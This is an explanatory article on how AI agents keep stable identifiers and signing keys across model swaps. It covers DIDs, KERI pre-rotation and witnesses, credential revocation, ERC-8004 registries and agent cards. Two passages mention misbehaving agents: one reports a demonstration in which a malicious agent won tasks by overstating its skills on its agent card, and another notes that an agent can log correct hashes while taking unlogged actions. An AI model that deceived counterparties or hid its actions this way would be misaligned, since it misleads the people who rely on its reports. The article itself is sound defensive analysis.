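# Persistent identifiers and key continuity for AI agents across model updates

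## What is an agent's identifier, and what does a model update leave unchanged?

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to act for someone, for example by querying a database or placing an order. An agent that stays in service for months deals repeatedly with the same people, firms and other agents. These counterparties usually recognise it by a persistent identifier, which is a name meant to refer to the same thing for as long as anyone needs it to, and a cryptographic key, which the agent uses to sign what it sends. Both can stay in place when the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent and decides what it runs) replaces the model.

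Many agents have neither an identifier nor a key of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords that programs present to one another, and the rest lend them the credentials of human staff. A counterparty cannot tell apart agents that share a key, so the question of what a model update leaves unchanged arises only for the minority of agents that have their own identities.

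Suppose a wholesaler runs such an agent to buy packaging from a supplier. The supplier ships first and is paid thirty days later, so it extends credit on every order. Over 200 orders, payment has always arrived on time. The wholesaler then replaces the agent's model with a newer one overnight, and order 201 arrives the next morning under the same name, with a valid signature from the same key. The supplier has to decide whether to ship on the same terms.

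### The parts of an agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, once had an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent kept the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. According to Anthropic, it used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and got its instructions from a system prompt, the text an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. Staff called the agent Claudius to distinguish it from other uses of Claude. If Anthropic had switched it to a different model, customers would still have been buying from Claudius.

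The same division applies to the purchasing agent:

| Part | What it is | After the overnight swap |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained parameters of the model | New |
| Configuration | Everything the operator sets around the model: system prompt, tools, permissions, memory settings, software version | Same, if the operator leaves it alone |
| Memory | Stored records of past dealings, which the software puts in front of the model again when they matter | Same |
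| Running software | The program that passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model requests | Same, unless the new model needs a different program |
| Host | The machine or cloud account where that program runs | Same |
| Operator | The wholesaler | Same |
| Name and key | What the supplier recognises | Same |

Operators commonly rent models that run on a provider's machines, and the agent's software reaches them over a network. Changing the model may then take one line in a settings file, or no action at all. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers three policies for each model deployment. The operator can refuse automatic upgrades, in which case the deployment stops working when Microsoft retires the model. The other two policies upgrade the deployment automatically, either when a new default version comes out or when the current version expires. Microsoft gives customers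 at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and warns them that behaviour may change.

A router loosens the connection further. Microsoft also sells a service that picks a model for each request from a pool, and InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) covers a refresh that added Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and dropped four older models. Operators on the default settings got the new pool at the same network address without redeploying. InfoQ quotes Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer, as saying that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." Each reply names the model that produced it, so the wholesaler could track which model it was using, but the supplier could not because it receives only the finished order.

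The table shows the simplest case, but a real upgrade may well change several rows at once, because Microsoft advises customers to test their applications on a new version and update their code and configuration to take advantage of it.

Some designers deliberately put everything they regard as the agent outside the model's weights. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet and has no memory of its own between sessions. The paper locates Ada's identity in a document called the Card, which software inserts into every session. The Card sets out eleven values and how each can fail, along with a fixed sentence that goes into every call to the model. In principle, another model could read the same Card.

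Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, turn this kind of design into a definition. They write the lasting agent at time t as P(t) = (I, M, B), where I is its identity record, M its memory and unfinished work, and B its "body", meaning code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the program that drives it and the host form a separate group that the operator may replace. With v standing for a version label, a move to a new model counts as a pure migration only if

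v_I(t+1) = v_I(t),  v_M(t) ≤ v_M(t+1),  v_B(t+1) = v_B(t).

The three conditions are that the identity record keeps its version, the body keeps its version, and the later memory continues the earlier one without a reset (written ≤). None of them involves the weights. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, changing both the model and the program that drives it. The identity record, memory, body version and old task numbers all survived. Zhao and Zhao claim only what they call mechanical continuity, in their own system, and say that their tests do not establish equal behaviour.

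Whether an updated agent is "the same" depends on what counts as its identity. Otsuka and colleagues separate the identity of a model, which a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint computed from the file) can establish, from the identity of an agent, which lies in its configuration and runtime state. They also give separate identities to the running process and to authority delegated by a person or firm. Under this scheme, the wholesaler's swap produces a new model identity and leaves the agent's identity largely unchanged. Other researchers use "identity" to mean conduct, which a supplier may also reasonably care about. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether an agent keeps to its declared self-description when the model varies, and expressly excludes cryptographic identity from its measurements.

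### Names, keys and credentials

A key pair is two linked numbers that a program generates together. *Controller Documents 1.0* (2024), a draft from the web standards body W3C, describes using the private key to generate digital proofs and the public key to verify them. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks.

To sign order 201, the agent's software runs a signing function on the text of the order and the private key to produce a short string, the signature. The supplier runs a checking function on the order, the signature and the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the order or signed it with a different private key. If it passes, the supplier knows that somebody able to use the private key signed exactly this text. The model may have chosen the quantities and the wording, but ordinary software computed the signature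 with a key from the operator's storage, so replacing the model need not change the key.

An identifier is only a name, and anyone can type it. An operator could use the public key as the name, but then the name would have to change whenever the key did, and careful operators replace keys periodically and must replace any that leak. A common remedy is to keep the name fixed and separately publish a list of its currently valid keys.

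The decentralized identifier, or DID, works this way. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1*, a W3C specification that reached the stage of candidate recommendation in March 2026, define a DID as a text string in three parts: the letters "did", the name of a method for looking it up, and a string specific to that method. Looking it up returns a DID document. One for the purchasing agent, without the opening line that names the vocabulary, might run:

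```
{
  "id": "did:example:purchasing-agent",
  "controller": "did:example:wholesaler",
  "authentication": [{
    "id": "did:example:purchasing-agent#keys-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:example:purchasing-agent",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mk..."
  }]
}
```

The top line gives the agent's name. The line below it names the controller, here the wholesaler. Sporny and colleagues define the controller as whoever can change the document. The block under "authentication" holds the public key that the supplier uses to check signatures. Nothing in the document refers to a model, a prompt or a version number, so the wholesaler can swap the model without editing the document.

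Under W3C's *Controlled Identifiers v1.0*, on which DIDs build, an identifier's current document is authoritative. A supplier who looks up the agent therefore finds its current keys, and needs another record, such as a key event log (a signed list of every key change), to see how they relate to the keys from a year ago.

Credentials add statements that other parties make about the holder of a name. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley et al., 2025) gives the example of Example University issuing a credential stating that Pat is one of its alumni. The credential contains the issuer, the subject, the claim, the date it becomes valid and the university's signature. Pat holds it and shows it to a verifier, such as an employer, who checks the signature against the university's public key.

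For the purchasing agent, the wholesaler might sign a credential stating that the holder of did:example:purchasing-agent may place orders of up to €20,000 in the wholesaler's name until 31 December. The supplier checks the signature, the dates and whether the wholesaler has withdrawn the credential. Sporny and colleagues stress that verifying a credential does not make its claims true, so the supplier still has to judge whether to rely on them. If a trade association certified in March that the agent handles invoices correctly, and the wholesaler replaced the model in October, the certificate would still pass these checks until it expired or the association withdrew it, even though the association had tested an agent with different weights.

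### Three questions about order 201

The supplier's record of 200 orders reflects several things at once, including the agent's model and the wholesaler's payment procedures. If the wholesaler's accounts department pays every approved invoice by standing procedure, the model may have had very little to do with the punctual payments, and swapping it hardly matters. If the agent matched deliveries to invoices and decided when to release the money, the swap could matter a great deal. The supplier usually cannot see which is the case. It is worried about three separate things: whether the same party controls the key, whether the same configuration is running, and whether the agent will behave the same way. The signature on order 201 passes its check whether or not any of these is true.

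Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker can steal an agent's credentials without any change to the underlying model. A thief who copies the purchasing agent's whole directory, including its key, controls an agent with the same name, prompt and memory, and can run it on the same rented model. Zhao and Zhao argue that a stable name is not enough because an agent's files can be copied to two servers, and both copies then have the same identifier. Their system fences off an old copy that obeys its rules, but they concede that stopping a malicious copy with working credentials requires someone to revoke the credentials or enforce the limit from outside. How much the thief can do also depends on which key leaked. With the authentication key he can sign orders, and with the keys that control the DID document he can replace the wholesaler's keys with his own.

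"The same party" can refer to more than one role. *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors*, Saucier's position paper for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, also uses a procurement agent as an example. The agent is the subject of the identifier, the company is its controller, a department or internal service operates the agent, and the organisation or one of its clients benefits. In the running example, the wholesaler is controller, operator and beneficiary. If it hired an outside firm to run the agent, the supplier would have to ask whether the wholesaler or the firm holds the key.

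An agent's configuration can change while its operator, key and weights stay the same. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessors on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending business and tries to end with as much money as possible. A second run changed only the reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through before it acts. The model did much better at "High" than at "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs guesses that at "Max" the model fills its working memory sooner and has to condense its notes more often, so it forgets more. A supplier could not have detected the difference by checking the agent's signatures.

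An agent's behaviour can change even when its operator and the operator's settings stay the same, which is the case closest to the overnight swap. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models shop on a mock retail page that showed eight products in two rows. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's purchases shifted substantially between products, and its preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Those models are now old, but Andon Labs has a more recent comparison involving suppliers. In its simulated business, Opus 4.7 bargained prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. If the wholesaler had moved its agent from 4.8 to 4.7, the supplier could have faced a much harder negotiator under the same name.

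Neither experiment followed a real agent with a payment record through a real upgrade, so they show that such shifts occur but give little evidence of how often a trading partner would notice one. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input. Even without an update, the agent would not have handled order 201 exactly as it handled order 200, so the supplier would need to know how much the agent ordinarily varies before blaming anything on the new model.

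## How can an identifier outlive its keys?

The simplest kind of DID, did:key, uses the public key itself as the name, written as text after the prefix "did:key:". The supplier can compute the whole DID document from the name, so it needs no registry, but this also means nobody can edit the document. If the key leaks, the wholesaler has to abandon the name too, and its record of 200 paid orders stays attached to the old name.

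Websites handle key changes with certificates. A certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, signs a statement that a key belongs to a domain name, and signs a new one when the site changes its key. Smith (2023), in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)*, objects that nothing in the new certificate connects the new key to the old one. Visitors must trust the authority, and an attacker who deceives it gets a certificate that passes the same checks. Smith considers changing keys this way little better than starting again with a new name each time, and he suspects that this problem contributed to the failure of the "web of trust" used by the encryption program PGP.

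Smith's alternative is KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure). His 2023 draft for the internet standards body IETF expired in January 2024, but Trust over IP, an industry foundation for digital identity standards, now publishes the design as the *KERI specification*, currently at version 1.1. The specification describes a name that anyone can check without a registrar, as with did:key, but whose keys the owner can replace.

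### The log behind the name

The owner, here the wholesaler, starts by generating two key pairs, K0 and K1. K0 will sign the agent's messages from now on. K1 goes into storage, and the owner publishes only its hash, written H(K1), from which nobody can work back to the key. The owner then writes the first entry of a key event log, the inception event. Without its formatting fields, it might read:

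```
event 0 (inception)
  name:                 hash of this event
  signing keys:         K0               threshold: 1
  hashes of next keys:  H(K1)            threshold: 1
  witnesses:            W1, W2, W3, W4   threshold: 3
```

Once the rest of the entry is written, the owner's software fills the name field with placeholder characters, hashes the whole entry and writes the result into the field. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check the name. Changing a single character of the entry would produce a different name, so an attacker cannot put his own keys into the first entry and keep the same name.

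To replace K0, the owner generates K2 and publishes a rotation event, which reveals K1 and contains H(K2). After a second rotation the log looks like this:

| Event | Signing key | Hash of the next key | Hash of the previous event | Signature from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, inception | K0 | H(K1) | none | K0 |
| 1, rotation | K1 | H(K2) | hash of event 0 | K1 |
| 2, rotation | K2 | H(K3) | hash of event 1 | K2 |

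A supplier that meets the agent for the first time after event 2 gets a copy of the log. It hashes event 0, compares the result with the agent's name and checks K0's signature. Next, it checks that event 1 contains the hash of event 0. It then hashes the newly revealed K1, compares the result with the H(K1) that the owner published in event 0, and checks K1's signature. It checks event 2 the same way. The supplier now knows that K2 is the current key and uses it to check the latest order.

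The owner signs event 1 with K1, whose hash was published in event 0. K0, the key that signs orders, cannot be used to choose its successor. Trust over IP calls this arrangement pre-rotation. Publishing K1 itself in event 0 would also have fixed the successor, but attackers could then have worked on the public key for as long as K1 waited in storage. A future quantum computer might derive private keys from public ones, but Trust over IP expects strong hashes to withstand one. Trust over IP also calculates that a million supercomputers, together trying 2^70 values a second, would need about 8.6 billion years to search through every 128-bit secret.

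Between rotations, the owner can add interaction events, which do not change the keys. These events contain hashes of outside data, such as a credential or an order, which ties the data to a place in the log. The owner ends the log by publishing a rotation that lists no next keys.

### Two thresholds

An event can list several keys, and the owner must then specify how many of them need to sign. KERI uses two thresholds because signing and rotating are separate powers. The signing threshold covers the keys in current use, and the rotation threshold covers the keys the owner has so far published only as hashes. A rotation is valid if its signatures meet both the signing threshold in the new event and the rotation threshold the owner set in the previous event.

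In one of Trust over IP's examples, the owner publishes hashes of five next keys. Three main keys have a weight of 1/2 each, and two reserve keys have a weight of 1/4 each. The weights of the keys that sign a rotation must add up to at least 1. Normally any two main keys are enough and the reserves stay hidden. If two main keys become unavailable, the third can sign the rotation together with both reserves, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The rotation gives each of these three keys a signing weight of 1/2, so from then on any two of them can sign for the identifier.

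An earlier version of KERI made it harder to hold keys back this way because, under the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Next Key Configuration Commitment*, the owner combined the hashes of all the next keys and of the threshold into one value. Version 1.1 lists a separate hash for each key, so a verifier can check the keys that the owner reveals and ignore the rest. Separating signing from rotation also lets an owner hand signing to an outside firm and keep control of rotation.

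### Witnesses and the first-seen rule

The chain of hashes prevents anyone from altering an old entry undetected, but whoever holds the keys can still write two versions of event 2 and show one to the supplier and the other to a bank. Each version would pass every check described so far.

KERI's first defence is a set of witnesses, which are servers that the owner names in the log. A witness checks each new event, signs a receipt for the first valid version it receives, and refuses later versions, except for certain repairs that an owner can make after a theft. An event counts once M of the N witnesses have signed receipts. Any two groups of M witnesses share at least 2M − N members. If that number is larger than F, the number of witnesses that might cheat, a dishonest owner can't get enough receipts for two versions of the same event, because at least one honest witness would have to break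 its rule and sign both. The log must also keep working when F witnesses are out of service, so M cannot exceed N − F. With four witnesses, one of which may be faulty, a threshold of three satisfies both conditions, since 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 is more than 1 and three witnesses remain when one fails. Trust over IP's sample inception event uses the same number of witnesses and the same threshold.

However, the owner chooses the witnesses and could choose accomplices, so verifiers can run or hire their own servers, which KERI calls watchers. A watcher collects copies of logs and keeps the first version of each event it receives, under the rule "first seen, always seen, never unseen." If a second valid version arrives, the conflict proves that something is wrong, but not whether a dishonest owner or a thief is responsible. Trust over IP requires verifiers to stop trusting the identifier until the owner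 has resolved the conflict.

This protection depends on having independent copies of the log to compare. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's DID method, did:keri, turns a KERI log into a DID document but does not specify how a verifier finds the log. A new supplier that gets its only copy from the agent would have nothing to compare it with.

### What a thief can do, and what the owner can recover

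Suppose the log stands at event 1. K1 signs orders, and K2 is in storage with only its hash public.

A thief who steals the current key, K1, can sign orders and add interaction events, but he cannot move the agent to his own key because event 2 needs a signature from K2. Once the wholesaler publishes event 2, K1 is no longer valid for new orders. If the thief has added interaction events, the wholesaler can give its rotation the same number as the first of them. This forks the log, and verifiers follow the wholesaler's branch and treat the thief's as disputed. A rotation can displace interaction events only as far back as the previous rotation. It does not undo a shipment already sent on a forged order, and Trust over IP holds the owner responsible for what its stolen keys signed.

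The three-event example has a weakness, also described in the specification. K1 now signs orders, but it also authorised event 1. The thief can therefore write a rival event 1 that contains the hash of his own key and names his own witnesses. The old supplier will refuse this event, because one ordinary rotation can never displace another. A new supplier might accept it if the thief can keep every copy of the real log from reaching that supplier. The wholesaler can avoid this by using each rotation key only once. Event 1 would then reveal K1 with a signing weight of zero and introduce a separate key for signing orders. A thief who stole that separate key could still forge orders, but he could not rewrite event 1.

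Theft of the next key, K2, is much worse. The thief can publish his own event 2, which reveals K2 and contains the hash of another key that only he has. He does not need K1, and he can appoint new witnesses in the same event. Trust over IP acknowledges that this can "effectively and irreversibly capture control of the identifier." When the wholesaler publishes its own event 2, everyone who saw the thief's version first will take the wholesaler for the impostor. If the wholesaler discovers the theft before the thief acts, KERI's rules still allow it to keep control by immediately publishing an event 2 that gives K2 no signing weight and includes a fresh signing key and H(K3). The thief does not have K3, so he can no longer extend the log.

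With both keys, the thief can also sign orders immediately and delay the takeover. An ordinary rotation would not lock him out, because it would make K2 the new signing key, and he already has K2. This is a realistic risk for AI agents. The thief in the earlier example copied the purchasing agent's whole directory, so he would get both keys if the automatic rotation software stored K2 in the same place as K1. Pre-rotation assumes that the owner can store the next key somewhere secure, since nobody needs it until the next rotation. An operator that leaves it on the agent's server gets very little from the scheme.

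The wholesaler can prepare to recover the agent's identifier from a thief by making it a delegate of its own company identifier. The agent's first event then names the company as delegator, and every later rotation in the agent's log counts only if the company's log contains a hash of it. A thief with both of the agent's keys would still need the company to approve his rotation. If the company approved it by mistake, the company and the agent's rightful key holder could still replace it with a later approved rotation, unless the thief had already had a second one approved. Trust over IP warns delegators against automatically approving a rotation that replaces too many of the witnesses, since a thief would want to replace them. Under did:keri, if the company abandons its own identifier, its delegates count as abandoned too.

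A forked log can also appear without a recent theft, for example when someone cracks a key that the owner retired years ago and writes an alternative history from that point. Verifiers who already have the original will reject the forgery, but anyone else who encounters both versions should trust neither until they know which came first. The owner can repair the log if the branches differ only in interaction events since the last rotation. If two ordinary rotations compete and the identifier has no delegator, KERI has no repair, and the parties have to settle the dispute another way. Trust over IP suggests comparing when observers trusted by both sides first received each version.

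### Names that depend on a website or a directory

KERI needs special software on both sides. The Decentralized Identity Foundation tells users of did:keri to check the log themselves with that software even when they use a lookup service, because the service's signature proves nothing about the keys. Other DID methods are easier to use, but they require the supplier to trust more people.

| Method | Who can change the keys | Where the log is | Whom the verifier must trust |
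|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | Nobody | There is none | Only the holder of the key |
| did:web | Whoever controls the website | There is none, only the current document | The domain registrar, the web host and the certificate authorities |
| did:webvh | Holders of the update keys listed in the log | A file on the owner's website | The host to provide the newest entries, and the owner or its witnesses not to fork the log |
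| did:plc | Holders of the rotation keys listed in the log | A public directory that the social network company Bluesky set up | The directory's operator to publish every change |
| did:keri | Holders of the pre-rotated keys | Anywhere, usually with witnesses and watchers | Enough of the witnesses, or the verifier's own watchers |

With did:web, the supplier looks up the name did:web:wholesaler.example:purchasing by fetching a DID document from that path on the wholesaler's website. The wholesaler changes its key by editing this file. A hacker who gets into the web server can do the same, and if he later restores the original file, the supplier has no record of the other key. Anyone who buys the domain after it expires can also replace the key. For a supplier that already finds the wholesaler through its website, did:web adds little new risk, but it cannot give the supplier key continuity,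 meaning proof that each key follows from the one before.

did:webvh, whose last two letters stand for "verifiable history", adds such a proof. The owner publishes a log next to the DID document, and the name includes a hash calculated from the log's first entry. Each later entry contains a hash that depends on the one before it, and needs a signature from an update key. These keys are separate from the ones that sign orders, so a hacker who has only the web server can delete the log or serve an old copy but cannot add an entry. Pre-rotation and witnesses are optional. Without pre-rotation, a stolen update key is enough to take over the name. An owner who allows for it in the first entry can also move the log to another domain and keep the hash part of the name.

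In did:plc the name is also a hash of the first entry. The entry lists up to five rotation keys in order of priority. Any of them can sign a change, and for a limited time a higher-priority key can reverse a change made by a lower-priority one. The directory's operator cannot forge a change without a rotation key, but it can refuse to publish a valid one. It also records when each change arrived, and these times can decide a dispute between two rotation keys.

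If the key that signs orders leaks, which is the most common accident, did:webvh and did:plc protect the wholesaler about as well as KERI does, because in all three the agent's everyday signing key can't change the identifier's keys. KERI's advantage is greater when a thief targets the more powerful key that can change them, since pre-rotation keeps even that key's public half secret until its first use. An owner who turns on pre-rotation in did:webvh gets much of the same benefit.

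### Revocation and the order of events

In KERI, rotating a key also revokes the old one, while in the other methods the owner revokes a key by removing it from the document. Credentials need a separate revocation mechanism because the wholesaler cannot take back a file the agent already holds. For example, the wholesaler might decide in June to withdraw the agent's €20,000 ordering credential, which is valid until 31 December.

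One solution is a status list, as defined in W3C's Bitstring Status List standard. The issuer assigns each credential a position in a row of bits and writes that position, with the list's web address, into the credential. It signs and publishes the list. To withdraw a credential, the wholesaler, as issuer, changes its bit from 0 to 1, and suppliers see the change when they download the new list. Each list has room for at least 131,072 credentials, so the issuer cannot tell from a download which one a supplier is checking. However, a supplier using yesterday's copy will miss a revocation made this morning.

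The alternative is to issue credentials that last an hour or a day and have the agent regularly fetch new ones. The wholesaler revokes the agent's permission by refusing its next request. A thief can use a stolen credential only until it expires, but the agent cannot order anything if the wholesaler's issuing service is down. Short lifetimes suit a permission that the operator issues to its own agent, but they are less suitable for the trade association's certificate for handling invoices, since the association will not want to repeat its tests every day. The association would need a status list and would need to be told when the wholesaler changed the model.

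After a key is revoked, verifiers still have to decide which of its older signatures to accept. Suppose the agent signs order 180 with K1 on 3 March, a thief copies K1 on 10 April, and the wholesaler replaces the key on 12 April. In May somebody produces an order for €18,000, dated 5 March, with a valid signature from K1. Whoever signs a document can write any date on it, and the signature check accepts both the real order and the forged one. Rejecting everything K1 signed would invalidate the agent's genuine signatures, and accepting everything would let the thief backdate orders indefinitely.

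The supplier can settle this for itself if it logged order 180 on arrival and checked K1's status that day. An insurer or a court has more reason to doubt the supplier's records, and would want a sequence of events that neither trading partner could have rearranged afterwards. KERI provides one if the wholesaler puts a hash of order 180, which Trust over IP calls a seal, into an interaction event. The seal comes before the 12 April rotation in the log, so the order existed while K1 was still valid. The same method keeps a credential valid after its issuer changes keys, and lets the issuer revoke it later with a newer key.

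A dishonest owner can use the rule for displacing a thief's interaction events to disown events it signed itself. If the wholesaler regretted a purchase, it could claim that someone had stolen K1 and publish a rotation that moves the seal into the disputed branch. The supplier can defend itself by putting a hash of the wholesaler's event in its own log, which proves that the event existed before the rotation. It can also wait for the wholesaler's next rotation, after which no later rotation can displace the seal.

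This kind of log records the sequence of events but not when they happened. If the date matters, as with a payment deadline, the parties can send a hash of the order to a time-stamping service, which returns the hash with the time and its signature. They then have to trust the service's clock and key. Under did:web, the supplier should also keep copies of old DID documents, because once the wholesaler has removed K1 from its website, the supplier may have no other way to check the signature on order 180.

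## What do current identity schemes for agents keep constant?

According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, model or software version, wallet powers, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. Most schemes developers have proposed since 2025 cover the operator and the address. Few include the model, and those that do rely on the operator's own labels or on a single test done before the agent went into service.

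The wholesaler's purchasing agent is a useful test case. The supplier wants to know what it would see if the wholesaler replaced the model overnight or sold the agent to another firm.

### ERC-8004: an agent as a token

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many independent computers keep in agreement. It gave each agent a number, a web domain and a blockchain address. Whoever held the key behind the address could act for the agent, and only they could change the entry or replace the address. A thief who stole the key could therefore have taken the agent's number for good.

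In a later text on Ethereum's standards site, each agent becomes a token, an idea De Rossi and colleagues had listed only as a possible future direction. The contracts (programs stored on the blockchain) that went live on 29 January 2026 keep the token and add stricter rules for the agent's own key.

The wholesaler registers the purchasing agent by calling a function in the registry contract, which creates a token numbered, say, 4,205, and assigns it to the wholesaler's address. The agent's full identifier consists of the blockchain, the address of the registry and this number. The token follows the same standard as collectible NFTs, so existing wallets and marketplaces can display and transfer it. The token also points to a registration file outside the blockchain, which contains the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other programs can reach it.

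Two keys matter after that, according to *ERC-8004 Identity Registry*, a guide by the blockchain infrastructure company Quicknode. The owner's key can transfer the token, change the pointer to the registration file and choose the agent's wallet. The wallet's key signs what the agent does. A supplier checking order 201 should compare its signature with the wallet's address, not the owner's. The two are easy to confuse because the registry initially sets them to the same address.

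To replace the wallet, the owner sends a transaction naming the new address, and the contract accepts it only with a signature from the new wallet. The old wallet plays no part in the change, so a thief who steals its key cannot use it to choose the new wallet. The blockchain records each change. This gives the supplier much of what a key event log would, but without pre-rotation, so a thief who steals the owner's key can transfer the token immediately.

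A model update doesn't change any of this. The registration file has no field for the model, and the version numbers in Ethereum's examples are those of the protocols the agent supports. The wholesaler could mention the model in the description or in the small store of extra data that the contract keeps for each agent, but it isn't required to do so or to correct the entry later.

Even if the wholesaler edits the file, the supplier may not notice, because the blockchain records changes to the file's address but not to its contents. If the file is on an ordinary website, the wholesaler can rewrite it without changing its address. Quicknode recommends storage systems such as IPFS, where a file's address is computed from its contents, so any edit produces a new address and a new entry in the public record.

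### The objection about the language model

In the *ERC-8004* thread on Ethereum Magicians, the forum where developers discuss the standard, a poster who described himself as an AI developer unfamiliar with blockchains noted that the language model is not part of the agent's signature in either ERC-8004 or A2A, a protocol that agents use to exchange tasks and messages. He wrote that agents can behave very differently depending on the model, and asked whether there was any way to ensure consistent behaviour. The reply was that services that depend on a particular model should design their validation to check it, either by having somebody rerun the job or by having hardware attest to what ran. Other services could rely on reputation.

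This division of labour is reasonable, but neither half works well yet. ERC-8004 includes a Validation Registry, through which an agent's owner can ask a named validator to check a piece of work and return a score from 0 to 100. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no deployment of this registry on the three blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, reports that the registry's designers withdrew it for rework and that it was still missing from the official deployment in September. Teams that want validation have to arrange it with a particular provider. Running a job again is also a weak test of which model did it originally, since the same weights can give different outputs from the same input.

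Clients attach their feedback to the agent's number, which stays the same after a model update, so the agent's reputation still includes scores from before the wholesaler replaced its model. Singh warns that "last month's feedback describes last month's agent." The scores are also poor evidence about the earlier agent. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probably accounts run by parties posing as many separate reviewers. Without those reviewers, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base had no valid feedback left. An attacker on any of the three chains could fabricate or ruin a reputation for a median cost of less than six US cents.

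Developers have proposed additions that only partly fill the gap. ERC-8126, a companion standard on Ethereum's site, combines five checks on an agent into a risk score. The checks cover the agent's token, media, contract code, web application and wallet, so changing only the model would not change the score.

Merlini Ferrão, a developer who runs registered agents, proposes in *On-Chain Input Trust Boundaries for ERC-8004 Agents* (May 2026) that an agent's software log a hash after each significant action. The hash covers the agent's identifier, its model, the model's provider and two lists of permissions, so a client could notice if one of them had changed since registration. The hash does not cover the system prompt. The operator declares the hashed values, however, and could declare one model and run another. Merlini Ferrão also concedes that an agent can log correct hashes while taking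 other actions that it does not log.

### What passes to a new owner

If the wholesaler sells the agent, it transfers the token. The contract then clears the wallet address, and no signature counts as the agent's until the buyer authorises a wallet of its own. This protects the buyer, who would otherwise inherit a key that the seller still holds. The supplier can also see the break if it checks the record.

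The number and the feedback stay with the token. According to Quicknode, the designers rejected non-transferable tokens because a company that buys a working agent may have good reasons to keep its history. Transferable tokens also let people buy a clean record, so Singh advises checking for changes of owner before trusting an agent's history.

ERC-8217, another companion standard on Ethereum's site, lets an owner bind an agent's registration to a second token, so that whoever buys that token gains control of the agent. A supplier that watches only the registry's transfer record might then miss a sale.

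This system currently serves few working agents. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 registrations on the three chains by mid-May 2026. More than half of those on Ethereum did not point to a registration file, and a few bulk transactions had created 48.3% of them. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file with at least one service address. Few registered agents therefore have counterparties who could have experienced a model update and reported on it, and the standard is still a draft.

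### Agent cards and names with a version

A2A, which Google started, identifies agents through the agent card, a file at a standard location on the operator's website that lists the agent's name, address, version and skills. The operator can sign the card, though A2A does not require it. The signature covers only the card, so it stays valid after a model swap as long as the operator doesn't change the card's text.

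A card therefore has roughly the strengths and weaknesses of a did:web document, and A2A does not link a new key to the old one. If the wholesaler sold its domain along with the agent, the supplier would find the new owner's card at the same address. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes the Agent Network Protocol, which uses DIDs to identify agents when it routes messages between them. How well a DID survives a key change depends on the DID method.

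The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a 2025 proposal for a directory modelled on the internet's domain name system. Unlike the other schemes here, it puts a version number in the name itself. The purchasing agent might be named a2a://purchasing.orders.wholesaler.v2.1, which gives the protocol, agent, capability, provider and version. A certificate authority vouches for the link between that name and a key. When the wholesaler moves to version 2.2, the supplier sees a different name.

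This makes an update visible, which none of the schemes described so far can guarantee. But the supplier's record of 200 paid orders belongs to version 2.1, so the supplier has to decide how much of it carries over to the new version. A well-run supplier might base credit on the provider's part of the name and treat a version change as a reason to watch the next few orders more closely.

The weakness is that the operator assigns the version number. A wholesaler will probably raise it after rewriting its order-handling code, but may not think of an automatic model upgrade by its cloud provider as a new version. The name will then stay the same through the kind of change that the supplier worries about.

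### Credentials that name the model

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the model in the agent's credentials and has an outside party check it. This was partly a response to the security firm Trustwave, which had shown that a malicious agent could win every task by exaggerating its skills on its agent card, without breaking any authentication rule.

In one scheme, the agent's controller creates two key pairs and registers a DID on Ethereum. The administrative key can change the DID document, and the operational key signs the agent's everyday messages. The agent then asks issuers for credentials covering its origin (including the base model and the sources of its training data), its capabilities (including benchmark scores), and its compliance with regulations.

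The issuer checks the agent's claim about its model using a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that some providers can build into the text their models produce. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and runs a public detection program on the reply. If the program finds the claimed model's pattern, the issuer signs a credential naming that model. The method works only for models whose providers add a watermark and publish a way to detect it. Xu and colleagues measured the cost and speed of their system but report no test of whether the watermark check would catch a substituted model.

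When the purchasing agent later contacts the supplier, the supplier's software sends a random number. The agent returns it with its credentials, signed with the operational key, and the supplier checks the signatures, the issuers and the expiry dates. The supplier can then test the agent's current state in two ways:

- A readiness probe asks the agent to do a small job with its tools. In the authors' example it summarises a text, looks up the date and computes a hash of the text.
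- A context check asks for a signed hash of the conversation so far, which shows whether the agent has lost its place.

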